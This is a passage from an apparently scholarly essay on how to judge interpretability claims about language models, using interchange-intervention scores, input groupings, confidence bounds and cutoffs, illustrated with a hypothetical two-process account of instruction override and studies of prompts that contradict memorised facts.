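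This check wouldn't be enough for unrestricted maps. The construction in Sutter and colleagues' proof could convert a mixture into activations extremely close to those of a real prompt that gets an English reply. The activations would look normal even though the map had determined the answer.

### When several explanations pass

A real fit may not be unique. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Some of this non-uniqueness is harmless, as when a network keeps two pulls separate in one layer and merges them in a later one.

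Incompatible explanations are more worrying. If two models predict different replies after an analyst overwrites the same activations with the same values, at least one of them is wrong about that swap. Incompatible explanations can therefore both score perfectly only if they use different sites or maps, or make the same predictions on every swap the analyst ran.

More varied prompts can help when competing explanations make the same predictions. Suppose every English request in the test is long and every French one is short. A site that records length would then pass every test of $D$, however many swaps were made between these prompts. Adding short English requests and long French ones could reveal the mistake.

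If explanations differ in their sites or maps, a high score for the two-process model shows that it can fit. Showing that it fits better than a rival requires an equally hard search for an alignment for the rival.

### Four controls for a two-process claim

Each control should repeat the search with the same kind of map, number of dimensions, amount of data and training time. Otherwise a control may score low just because its search was weaker.

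1. Run the search on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Its score shows how much fit the search can produce without anything the network has learned. This may be well above the floor even with linear maps, since the benchmark CausalGym found that distributed alignment search produces effects in newly initialised models. If saved versions from training are available, the analyst can also check whether the score rises as the model learns to follow the instruction.

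2. Shuffle the labels, so that requests count as $D = 2$ or $D = 0$ at random, whatever their language. A high score on the training pairs would show that the map can memorise arbitrary labels. CausalGym subtracts the score on a similar control. After that subtraction, Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate, distributed alignment search beat whole-state swaps on the median task at only two of nine model sizes. This control applies to a task as a whole, so the analyst still needs the whole-state comparison at each site.

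3. Test a false high-level model of equal size. For example, two conditions favour English: the request is in English, and the prompt gives the instruction only once. Let one variable record whether at least one condition holds and another whether exactly one holds, and let the output be English when the first is true and the second is false. This model gives the right reply for all four prompt types. But it predicts English when the analyst copies its first variable from a $(2, 3)$ prompt into a $(0, 3)$ prompt, while the two-process model predicts French for that pair at either of its sites. If the false model scores as well as the two-process model, the score is no reason to believe in $D$ and $I$.

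4. Hold out prompts that differ in more than their exact wording. The test should use topics, names and phrasings that never appeared in training, and preferably another reply language. If $D$ is a standing pull towards English, a direction learned from prompts that ask for French should also work on prompts that ask for German.

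## Finding the inputs on which a partial model holds

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a high-level model that correctly predicts the results of 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading. The answer depends on how the failures are spread over the inputs.

Suppose an analyst tests every pair from 1,000 prompts. In one network, all swaps among 837 of the prompts succeed, and every swap involving any of the other 163 fails. The score is 70%, and the model holds exactly on about 84% of the prompts. In another network, each swap has a 70% chance of success, independently of the others. The score is again about 70%, but the largest set of prompts with no failures among them would contain only about 15, and the analyst could not tell from a prompt whether to trust the model on it.

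### Groups without failures

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, looked for sets of inputs on which a high-level model holds for a version of BERT. This BERT model judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "pugs" and "dogs". The high-level model has one variable, which records which of the two words entails the other, and it reverses the answer if the sentences contain a negation. They ran about 7 million swaps, one for every ordered pair of 2,678 examples, and connected two examples if the swaps between them succeeded in both directions. The high-level model holds exactly on any clique, which is a set in which every example connects to every other.

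The search found cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If half of all possible connections existed at random, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 members would be below $10^{-8}$, so these cliques are not due to chance. But the largest covers less than 4% of the examples. It contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (like "pugs"), so the network may treat one family of words this way and others differently. Larger cliques may exist, because the search was approximate and covered all pairs at only one site.

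They also required each clique to include both values of the variable. Otherwise, a clique might contain no swap that should change the answer, and a site that the network never uses would pass. Geiger and colleagues' later BERT study, which sampled 1,000 examples, similarly required the clique to contain at least one swap that should change the answer, and limited its conclusions to the examples in the clique. One such swap is very little evidence if the clique is large.

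### Trading strength for faithfulness

Pîslar and colleagues consider exact cliques too rigid because a single failed swap breaks one. So they allow some failures and let different high-level models describe different inputs.

They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then tested seven high-level models at each layer. Each model has one intermediate variable, which holds one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. Up to layer 4 the network kept the numbers separate, and at layer 11 only the model for the total fitted. Between those layers, the other six models fitted partially. The model for the total scored 100% at every layer, but it is trivial for this task because its variable is already the answer. Its perfect score shows only that the 256 dimensions they searched were enough to carry everything the output depends on.

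To divide the inputs among the models, they use a greedy procedure:

1. For each model, run the swaps between every pair of inputs. Give the pair a weight of 1 if both directions succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Choose a faithfulness level, such as 0.9.
3. For each model, rank the inputs by how well they connect to the others. Add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's average weight stays at or above the level.
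4. Assign the largest group to its model, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
5. Leave any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

The strength of the result is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model. If every input is assigned to the trivial model, faithfulness is perfect but strength is zero. Assigning them all to one non-trivial model gives full strength, but faithfulness is then just that model's ordinary IIA. In an example with eight inputs, a model that scores 29% overall scores 45% on five of them, so it covers five eighths of the inputs when the required faithfulness is 40%. This requirement applies within each group of inputs, so failures between groups don't count against the result.

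The other task was Boolean logic, with 64 inputs. Each prompt joins X and Y with "and" or "or", and may negate X, Y or the result. At layer 10, with a faithfulness level of 100%, no single model covered more than about half of the inputs. Coverage rose to 75% when a model of X, or of the operator in front of X, was combined with a model of that operator's output. It reached 88% when a model of the operator was combined with a model of the value X has after De Morgan's laws have moved the outer negation inside the brackets.

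At a level of 0.8, every model, single or combined, covered all 64 inputs, so that level does not distinguish between them, even though some represent different algorithms for the task. In the addition task at layer 7, combined models were likewise stronger at levels from 0.9 to 1, and the differences disappeared at 0.8.

In the logic task, 0.8 is only slightly above what an irrelevant site would score. Swapping any one of these variables should change the answer only about a quarter of the time, because the source often has the same value as the base and the variable often doesn't affect the answer (as with X in "X or True"). An irrelevant site would therefore score about 0.75, and 0.8 is only a fifth of the way from there to a perfect score.

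Models can also achieve some coverage even if their sites are irrelevant. X makes no difference to the answer in 32 of the 64 inputs. Among those inputs, a model of X predicts that no swap changes anything, so an irrelevant site would pass every test and the model would cover 50% of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. A second model could then add 16 of the remaining inputs, those on which its own variable has a particular value, bringing coverage to 75%. Only one reported combination, at 88%, exceeds this. Every model scored at least 80% overall, so the sites in the trained network do have some effect, but coverage of 50% or 75% is not in itself evidence for the models.

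### Good fit within groups, failure between them

Li and colleagues use a similar graph to diagnose a partial fit. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if the swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable in the high-level model. They then search for near-cliques, groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are consistent, so that a few failures don't break up a good group. The search starts separately from each of the ten best-connected inputs and repeatedly adds whichever input keeps the group densest. They remove the largest group and search again. Finally, they train a classifier to predict an input's group from its features, which tests whether the grouping extends to new inputs.

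This procedure produced their diagnosis of the "(A and B) or C" task, where a site with an IIA of about 0.78 for the final answer seemed to track only C. The inputs formed two groups, one where A and B are both true and one where they aren't, and the fit was near-perfect within each. The good fit in the first group is weak evidence, because the answer there is always True and no swap should change it.

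A failure between the groups occurs, for example, when A and B are true and C is false in the source, and A is false in the base. The high-level model predicts the source's answer, True, but the site carries over only the false C, so the network answers False. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a site that held exactly C would score 81% as a site for the answer. This is close to the observed 0.78, so the observed score reflects C rather than the answer, which is the variable in the hypothesis.

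The researchers also used the boundary to improve the high-level model. They added a variable for "A and B" and found a near-perfect site for it elsewhere in the network. They then repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker site for that variable, and in one of the resulting groups A was always false. They concluded from the full set of variables that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

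A more useful kind of boundary appeared in Gemma 2 2B, which read ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the network stores the position of the relevant sentence. At layer 15, only 24% of pairs were consistent with it. The good group was mostly questions about the first three sentences or the last one, and the hypothesis did badly on the six in between. A classifier that used only the position picked out new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of their pairs were consistent. When the classifier instead used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, the IIA was 98% and 97% of pairs were consistent.

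The position rule scores lower, but anyone can apply it to a prompt without running the network. The good group also includes several positions, so many swaps within it should change the answer, and an irrelevant site would fail those tests.

Li and colleagues' factual-recall results are weaker evidence. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for a site that holds the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and other attributes. IIA was 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were consistent. Two groups had an IIA of about 98%, one almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other of Spanish-speaking ones. A classifier predicted the groups of unseen cities with 90% accuracy. But in a group where every city has the same language, no swap should change the answer, so an irrelevant site would score 100%. The rule that a group must contain more than one value of the variable would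 have excluded both groups. Li and colleagues also treat the result as a failure, because the site does not transfer language between groups.

### A two-process model that holds for some prompts

A two-process model of instruction override might also hold for only some prompts. Suppose it fits when prompts ask for French or Spanish but not when they ask for Japanese. The analyst could then say that the network keeps the two pulls separate for French and Spanish instructions, but could not explain overrides in Japanese. Even this limited claim requires that the French and Spanish prompts include all four $(D, I)$ types, and that the swap from a $(2, 3)$ source into a $(0, 1)$ base succeeds on those prompts.

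The two-process model might instead hold only for some strengths of habit or instruction. This is harder to interpret because those strengths are variables in the model. Suppose the network's supposed $D$ site contains only a merged decision. The table shows how the two-process model would then score on different selections of prompts, with equal numbers of each prompt type.

| Prompts kept | Score of the two-process model | Swaps that should change the answer |
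|---|---|---|
| all four types | 75% | 4 of 16 |
| French requests only | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| English requests only | 50% | 0 of 4 |
| single instruction only | 100% | 2 of 4 |
| repeated instruction only | 100% | 0 of 4 |

Every prompt has either a single instruction or a repeated one. With a single instruction, the reply depends only on $D$, so a site that holds the decision behaves exactly like one that holds $D$. With a repeated instruction, the reply is always in French. The failures all come from swaps between the two groups, much as in the logic task. An analyst could therefore report that the two-process model holds perfectly within each group, for weak instructions and for strong ones, although this site holds no separate pull. The analyst should treat a boundary at instruction strength as a warning that the site may mix $D$ with $I$, not as a harmless limit on the claim.

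The greedy procedure of Pîslar and colleagues would choose an even less useful group here. It would add French requests first because they are involved in the fewest failures, and at a level of 100% it could not then add any English request. The two-process model would get a perfect score, but only on prompts where the instruction opposes no habit, so the group would contain no overrides.

Testing both pulls also makes large groups harder to find. Li and colleagues tested mostly single-variable models, and warn that errors may accumulate in models with more variables. For a two-process model, a consistent pair must pass four swaps, one in each direction at each site. If each swap independently succeeded 95% of the time, only about 81% of pairs would be consistent, well below the 98% that Li and colleagues require of a group. The analyst should therefore report the groups for each site as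 well as for both together.

### Selecting inputs until a model fits

Choosing inputs after seeing the results can make a poor model look good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general reason for caution. An explanation that answers every question about a network correctly also answers any smaller set of those questions correctly, so removing questions never rules out an explanation that fits exactly, but it can allow others to fit.

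The paper's example is a network with two parts, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if either part is 1. If the only test is to set the excluded parts to 0 and check the output, the circuits with A alone, B alone, and both parts all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are the same size. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out B alone, because the network outputs 1 but that circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves only the full circuit.

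Selecting inputs by their results is riskier than removing questions in general, because it removes the swaps that the model gets wrong. If the analyst keeps removing inputs until only one prompt is left, any model that predicts the reply to that prompt gets a perfect score. Reporting strength exposes this extreme case, but not the case in the table, where two groups with perfect scores together cover every prompt.

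One safeguard is to turn the group into a rule about prompts, such as "asks for French or Spanish", before running any new swaps. The analyst then scores every new prompt that satisfies the rule, including those on which the model fails. A search through many possible features would probably find some rule that fits the original results by chance, so a good score on those results is little evidence that the rule will hold on new prompts.

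The controls with random weights and shuffled labels should also include the selection of inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this good from the randomised versions:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised versions that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of randomised versions}}$$

With 20 randomised versions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A randomised version could count as doing as well as the original if it produces a group at least as large at the same faithfulness level.

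A trained network that computes only a merged decision could pass this test, since it has learned more structure than a random one. Inputs must therefore be selected for the rival models in the same way. In the $D$ and $I$ example, if the site holds $D$, the two-process model covers all four prompt types in one failure-free group, while the merged-decision model covers at most two types in any failure-free group. If the site holds the merged decision, the results reverse.

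## Choosing a cutoff

An analyst who has scored the two-process model and knows which prompts it covers still has to decide whether the score is good enough. Geiger and colleagues leave the cutoff $\eta$ to the user. Users have mostly chosen round numbers and rarely explain their choice.

### Cutoffs in use

Studies that select circuits by how much performance they recover often require 80% to 90%. *GKnow* (2026), which examines how language models handle gender, seeks the smallest circuits that recover at least 80%. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) considers a circuit sufficient if its accuracy is more than 90% of the full model's. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* selects circuits at 85%, as does Elimadi (2026) in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. Elimadi argues that anything below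 85% doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit, but this restates the cutoff without justifying it.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small language models detect arithmetic mistakes, and required a circuit to score between 99% and 101%. They started with the 100 highest-ranked connections, added 20 at a time, and stopped at the first circuit inside that window. The upper limit makes sense, because a circuit that outperforms the network has probably left something out. But they don't explain why the window is two points wide instead of ten, and a search that stops at the first score inside a narrow window may stop on a chance fluctuation.

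The exact cutoff matters little when every result that passes clears it by a wide margin. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) requires at least one measure to lie more than 1.8 standard deviations from random controls, and calls this a "heuristic floor". In ordinary (dense) models, every circuit that passed had a measure more than 5 standard deviations away.

Researchers who adopted the same cutoff would still reach different conclusions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices in finding the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, using only options from published work. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it used most and how large it was. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement put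 the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common put it mainly in the late layers. Fixing the threshold that determines circuit size reduced disagreement only to 70.7%, while fixing the evaluation metric reduced it to 59.4%.

### A result that changes with the cutoff

Elimadi asked whether a network with simpler representations also has smaller circuits. Two copies of GPT-2 small were trained further on the same text, one normally and one with small changes to its input vectors chosen to harm its performance. The adversarially trained copy was simpler by two measures. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer of the autoencoder's features were active on the indirect-object task. The table shows how many connections each copy's circuit needed to recover a given fraction of performance on that task.

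| Fraction required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% the simpler network needs the larger circuit, at 85% the two tie, and at 95% the simpler network's circuit is one eighth the size of the other's. The simpler network's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other adversarially trained copies that passed Elimadi's checks and in a pair trained on different text, so it isn't specific to one pair.

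With 1,000 connections, the ordinary copy recovers 0.87 and the adversarial copy 0.91. A cutoff of 0.90 falls between these scores, which is why a four-point gap becomes a fourfold difference in size in the table. The ordinary copy's score then barely rises, reaching only 0.91 at 8,000 connections, so in this range a small change in the cutoff greatly changes the required size. The score also doesn't always rise as the circuit grows. The adversarial copy recovers 0.97 with 2,000 connections but 0.92 with 4,000, so at a cutoff of 0.95 the smaller circuit passes and the larger one that contains it fails.

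In the logic and addition tasks of Pîslar and colleagues, competing models that differed at stricter cutoffs were indistinguishable at a cutoff of 0.8. A comparison of two-process and one-process models could change with the cutoff in the same way.

### Estimating the score

There are standard statistical methods for estimating how far a measured score may be from the true one. Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, applies these methods to interventions on networks. The true score is the average over the inputs and interventions that the analyst has declared. For the French case, these might be equal numbers of English and French requests, with swaps at the $D$ site from randomly chosen sources.

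If the analyst fixes the number of swaps in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed. For scores between 0 and 1, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true score with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires $\ln 40 / 0.005$, or 738, swaps. Halving the half-width requires about four times as many.

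Few analysts work this way. They check the score after 100 swaps, then after 200, and are tempted to stop when it looks good. Each check is another chance to pass by luck, so the guarantee for 738 swaps no longer holds. A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after every swap, with a 95% probability that all of the intervals contain the true score. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible sample sizes, giving size $n$ a share of $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$ so that the shares add up to 1. The freedom to stop at any time requires more swaps, and a half-width of 0.05 now takes 4,172.

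Asiaee's other version takes advantage of results that vary little. For each possible value of the true score, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if the value were right. If it is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the analyst can rule out any value against which the gambler reaches 20. In Asiaee's experiments, a perfect record over 125 tests was enough to certify a score of 0.95 with this method.

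Under the resulting stopping rule, the analyst names a target, continues until the lower end of the interval reaches it, and then declares the score certified. If the budget runs out first, the result is "not certified", though the true score may still meet the target.

Asiaee tried targets of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 on compressed versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. These versions kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each coordinate had a 50% chance of being swapped, the best version scored 0.689 and none could be certified at 0.90. When the chance was 10%, six versions passed at 0.90. The same version was still the best, but it now scored 0.990 and needed only 64 tests.

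Asiaee also tested circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by restoring their activations in a corrupted run. A 3-head circuit recovered 0.964 of the effect and a 13-head circuit recovered 0.972. The smaller circuit passed a cutoff of 0.95 after 840 tests and the larger one after 357, so this cutoff gives no reason to include the other ten heads. A cutoff of 0.97 falls between the two estimates, but 2,000 tests were too few to show that the 13-head circuit meets it, because its lower bound was still 0.966.

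Two practices slow certification. Sampling more of the swaps that have been failing is a good way to find problems, but in one borderline case it raised the median number of tests needed to certify 0.90 from 1,217 to 3,800. Searching many sites and reporting the best one requires a stricter standard for each site. With 20 candidate sites and a fixed number of swaps, dividing the 5% risk equally among the sites raises the requirement from 738 to 1,337 swaps per site.

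### What certification leaves open

A certified score reliably measures what the analyst chose to measure. Asiaee states that the method doesn't show that the metric captures the right notion of mechanism, or that the chosen abstraction has the network's causal structure. The two-process model and a rival could both have certified scores above 0.90 if they predicted the same result for most of the swaps.

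*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* shows that a high average score can hide failure on rare cases, which is a problem for work on overrides. The hand-found indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small recovers 95.6% of the average logit difference. It chooses the same name as the full network on 99.5% of the prompts that the network gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The network made only 225 mistakes on one test set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced every correct answer and none of the mistakes would agree with the network 99.1% of the time.

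The mistakes the circuit failed to reproduce were at least partly systematic. Restoring 63 combinations of attention head and token position that the circuit had left out raised the share of mistakes it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 points. The analyst should therefore apply any cutoff to the override prompts separately.

### Beating the one-process model

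One option is to drop the absolute cutoff and require the two-process model to be right more often than the one-process model on discriminating swaps, where the two models predict different replies. If every reply is in English or French, exactly one model is right on each of these swaps, so the two-process model does better if it is right more than half the time. If it is right on 60% of them, 185 swaps are enough to exclude a tie at 95% confidence.

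When the models also agree on some swaps, Asiaee recommends scoring both on the same sample and estimating the difference. The estimated difference between two of the compressed digit networks was 0.033. The Hoeffding interval extended 0.067 either side of this estimate, so it included zero and couldn't show which network scored higher. The betting interval extended only 0.016 either side, which was narrow enough to exclude zero.

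Beating a weak rival is little evidence that a model fits well. For example, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits beat all 100 random circuits used for comparison. A model that beats its rival 60% to 40% on the discriminating swaps is also wrong on 40% of them, and a third model might be right on all of them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly notes that rejecting the null hypothesis in its own test doesn't establish that an explanation is minimal or unique.

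Still, saying that a habit overrode the request for French is a comparative claim: two variables describe the network better than one. The merged-decision model is a serious rival to that claim, while a random circuit is not. If the two-process model fits better after an equally hard search for both, there is reason to keep the second variable even though neither model is complete. Absolute accuracy still seems to me worth the effort, though, because a two-process model that fits better with only 60% accuracy justifies the second variable but not an unqualified statement that the network contains two processes.

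### Saving more bits than it costs

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle is a way to trade accuracy against complexity. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* defines the best theory as the one that minimises the length of the theory in bits plus the length of the data encoded using the theory. Here the data would be the results of the swaps. Including the second variable would be justified only if it shortened the encoding of those results by more bits than it takes to describe the variable.

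Suppose the two-process model is right on 95% of 1,000 swaps and the one-process model on 80%. Someone who already has a model's predictions needs extra bits only to correct its mistakes. With an efficient code, a model of accuracy $a$ needs

$$-a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits per swap, which is 0.29 at 95% and 0.72 at 80%. The two-process model therefore saves about 436 bits over the 1,000 swaps. If the second variable takes 100 bits to describe, it is worth having. The same accounting penalises the lookup-table maps that can fit any algorithm to any network, since those maps would take a huge number of bits to write down.

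The difficulty is deciding how many bits the second variable takes. Naming a layer and a rule might take a few dozen. But the alignment also includes a direction, which takes 32,768 bits to write down in a network whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, at 8 bits per number. The second variable would then save more bits than it takes only after about 75,000 swaps. An analyst could get either verdict by choosing what to count or how many swaps to run.

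Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues build a theory of explanation on this principle in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). They accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power. Instead of adding the two lengths together, they look for the simplest explanation whose faithfulness reaches a "user-specified threshold", since the network is fully known. The user must therefore still choose a cutoff. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds that a short description of the parameters a network uses is only a proxy for a short description of what it computes with them.

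The choice of language can affect the result when there are only a few thousand swaps. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is the usual reason for ignoring the choice in the long run, but with so few swaps that number can be larger than the entire saving. It is better to choose the language in advance and report how many swaps it takes for the second variable to save as many bits as its description uses. That number is 230 for a 100-bit description and about 75,000 for a 32,768-bit one. Readers can then judge whether the direction should count.

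The data must also come from interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested measures including description length on ordinary behaviour, and none reliably detected their faulty explanations, most of which behaved just like the sound ones until someone intervened.

### Being right often enough to act on

A third approach starts from what someone wants to do with the model. Suppose a developer plans to strengthen the instruction inside the network and wants to know which prompts this will fix. Acting on a right prediction gains $b$, acting on a wrong one costs $c$, and doing nothing gains and costs nothing. If the model is right with probability $a$, acting on it is worthwhile on average when

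$$ab > (1 - a)c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

The cutoff is 0.8 when the loss from a wrong prediction is four times the gain from a right one, and 0.95 when it is 19 times the gain. By the same formula, 85% is the right cutoff for someone who loses about 5.7 times as much from a wrong prediction as they gain from a right one. None of the studies that use 85% mentions losses like these.

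The accuracy in the formula is accuracy on the planned interventions. A two-process model with an IIA of 95% might correctly predict the effect of strengthening a single instruction on English requests only 70% of the time. With $c = 4b$, the developer shouldn't rely on the model for those predictions, whatever its overall IIA.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) allows researchers with different purposes to value different qualities in an explanation. But whether a network has two competing processes surely can't depend on how much money a developer would lose by being wrong. A false model can also be useful. The diagonal direction described by Makelov and colleagues can steer a reply reliably even if the network doesn't use it on ordinary prompts. And if the one-process model predicts the planned interventions equally well, the developer doesn't need the second variable.

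A model that passes this test is accurate enough for a particular job, and the analyst should describe it that way. The broader the job, the closer a useful model must be to the truth. For example, a developer who needs to predict both the effect of strengthening the instruction and the result of the swap from a $(2, 3)$ source into a $(0, 1)$ base can't use a model that merges the pulls.

### A ceiling from noise or known answers

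The cutoff should allow for cases where a perfect score is impossible. If the network samples its replies, the same swap can produce English on one run and French on the next. Suppose two runs of a swap agree 96% of the time and all swaps are equally noisy. The more likely language then appears about 98% of the time, so no model can predict more than about 98% of replies, and a score of 97% is nearly as good as possible. Always taking the most probable token removes this noise and makes a score of 100% possible again.

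In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) based one of four cutoffs on noise, and set it before analysing a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. The explanation's predictions had to diverge from the network's by less than 0.0001, a level that McCann puts within the noise of the network's own output. The actual divergence was 1.74 times the cutoff. Because the cutoff was set in advance, this failure was hard to explain away.

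McCann admits that the explanation passed the other three cutoffs trivially, although they look just as demanding and two require correlations above 0.99. The explanation was built from the network's own weights, so the weights had to match, and the predicted effects were mathematically identical to the measured ones. Because the explanation could not fail these tests, the high cutoffs did not make them strict. When McCann used one network to predict effects in separately trained copies, where failure was possible, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

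A cutoff can also come from systems whose correct explanation everyone accepts. Méloux and colleagues assembled ten such systems, including a simulated gas, a predator-prey population, a logic circuit, an old computer processor and a transformer compiled from a known program. Each has a sound explanation and at least one faulty one. They concluded that a good measure should give sound explanations an error of at most 0.10 on a common scale, and faulty ones at least 0.15.

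These numbers are better justified than a round 85%, but they may not transfer to language models. Language models are not compiled from known programs, and the best short explanation of one might have an error of 0.2. Méloux and colleagues also chose the two numbers after seeing results on the benchmark and then used them to compare measures on it, so the numbers have not been independently tested even there.

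The remedy is to calibrate the cutoff on networks more like the one being studied. An analyst could train some copies of an architecture to keep $D$ and $I$ separate and others to merge them at the same site, then run the full search on both kinds. The cutoff would go in the gap between the two sets of scores. Sutter and colleagues found such a gap with linear maps, though networks trained to follow an algorithm are probably tidier than networks that learned one on their own.

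### Whether the lack of a sharp line matters

None of these approaches yields a single cutoff for every study, but many cases are clear without one, just as many people are clearly bald or clearly not even though no exact number of hairs separates the two groups. A two-process model that is right on 99% of discriminating swaps clearly fits, one that is right on 52% clearly doesn't, and an analyst can call one at 75% borderline.

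Mahale proposes that, for evidence to be fit for filing with a regulator, the most common statement should account for at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the combinations of choices, depending on how strict the regulator is. In Mahale's results it accounted for 41.1%, which falls well short whichever cutoff is used.

In other cases, one can check whether the exact cutoff matters by varying it. *SpatialChain* (2026) does this for a different kind of faithfulness, whether vision-language models reach correct answers through sound reasoning or by a shortcut. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shortcut rate is 0.9% at a cutoff of 0.4, 39.0% at both 0.5 and 0.6, and 47.3% at 0.7. Shortcut rates in general are nearly the same at 0.5 and 0.6, but this is only limited support for the published cutoff of 0.5, partly because the judge that assigns the scores uses only a few distinct values.

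*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes grading claims from A to E. A grade conveys more than pass or fail, but grading requires several vague cutoffs instead of one.

The more important problem with the baldness comparison is that a fit score depends on how it is measured, while the number of hairs on a head doesn't depend on who counts them. The best compressed digit network's score fell from 0.990 to 0.689 when the swaps became more severe. A score of 0.9 therefore isn't a definite amount of fit that people could judge to be enough or not enough until the analyst says which interventions it averages over, which maps were allowed and what an empty model would score.

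Some decisions require a cutoff, such as whether to file a document or deploy a repair. An arbitrary cutoff is good enough for these decisions, as it is for speed limits, provided people set it before they see the results.

### What to report

The table shows a possible report for the French case, with invented results. The two-process model is right on 60% of the swaps from a $(2, 3)$ source into a $(0, 1)$ base. It is right on 92% of each of the six other kinds of swap where it disagrees with the merged-decision or irrelevant-site model, and on all the remaining swaps.

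| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intervention distribution | swaps at the $D$ site, 738 for each of the 16 ordered pairs of prompt types, with topics not used in the search |
| Map class | rotation of the layer-14 vector at the last token, one dimension |
| Score | 94.5%, within 1.3 points at 95% confidence |
| Floor | 75% if the network works as one of the rivals describes; also the score of the same search on a network with random weights |
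| Rivals' scores | merged decision 77.5%, irrelevant site 77.5%, always instructed 76.5% |
| Most informative pair | 60% on $(2, 3)$ into $(0, 1)$, within 5 points |

The number of swaps per pair affects how precise each percentage is. If the analyst had spread 738 swaps over all 16 pairs, each pair would have had about 46, and the 60% could have been anywhere from 40% to 80%.

The last item is a curve over cutoffs, which here gives the number of pairs on which each model reaches a given accuracy:

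| Cutoff for each pair | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-process | 16 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Merged decision | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Irrelevant site | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Always instructed | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |

The two-process model leads at every cutoff up to 90%. At 95% it ties with the merged-decision and irrelevant-site models, because the only pairs left are those on which all three make the same prediction. A reader who saw only the 94.5% figure would not know that the model's lead depends on accepting some error on every swap where the models' predictions differ.

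## Grading the evidence for conflict in language models

Researchers have run many experiments on conflict inside language models, but hardly any were designed to compare a two-process model with a rival. The results still rule out some rivals, so we can grade the evidence. The oldest line of work concerns prompts that contradict facts. As in instruction override, the model has a habitual answer and the prompt supplies a different one, but here the prompt contains no instruction about which answer to give.

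### Facts that the prompt contradicts

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave Pythia-1.4B statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for Poland's capital. Across 62,992 pairings of a country with a wrong capital, the model gave the memorised city 43% of the time and the city from the prompt 26%. They then looked for attention heads whose output raised the logit of one city relative to the other. Multiplying the values of one of these heads by −0.7 cut memorised answers to 4% and raised answers from the prompt to 86.2%.

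The head is therefore relevant, but it probably doesn't hold the merged decision. If it did, reversing that decision should have switched answers in both directions, from Warsaw to London on some prompts and from London to Warsaw on others. But the model ended up giving the memorised city on hardly any prompts. The head seems to favour memorised capitals whichever answer the model gives, as a site for the pull of habit should.

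Other results are less favourable. Amplifying the head's output instead of reversing it raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues tried the same settings on CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, each paired with a false alternative. Memorised answers and answers from the prompt both became rarer, and invalid answers became more common. The head's weights mostly promote place names, so at best it promotes memorised answers only for geography.

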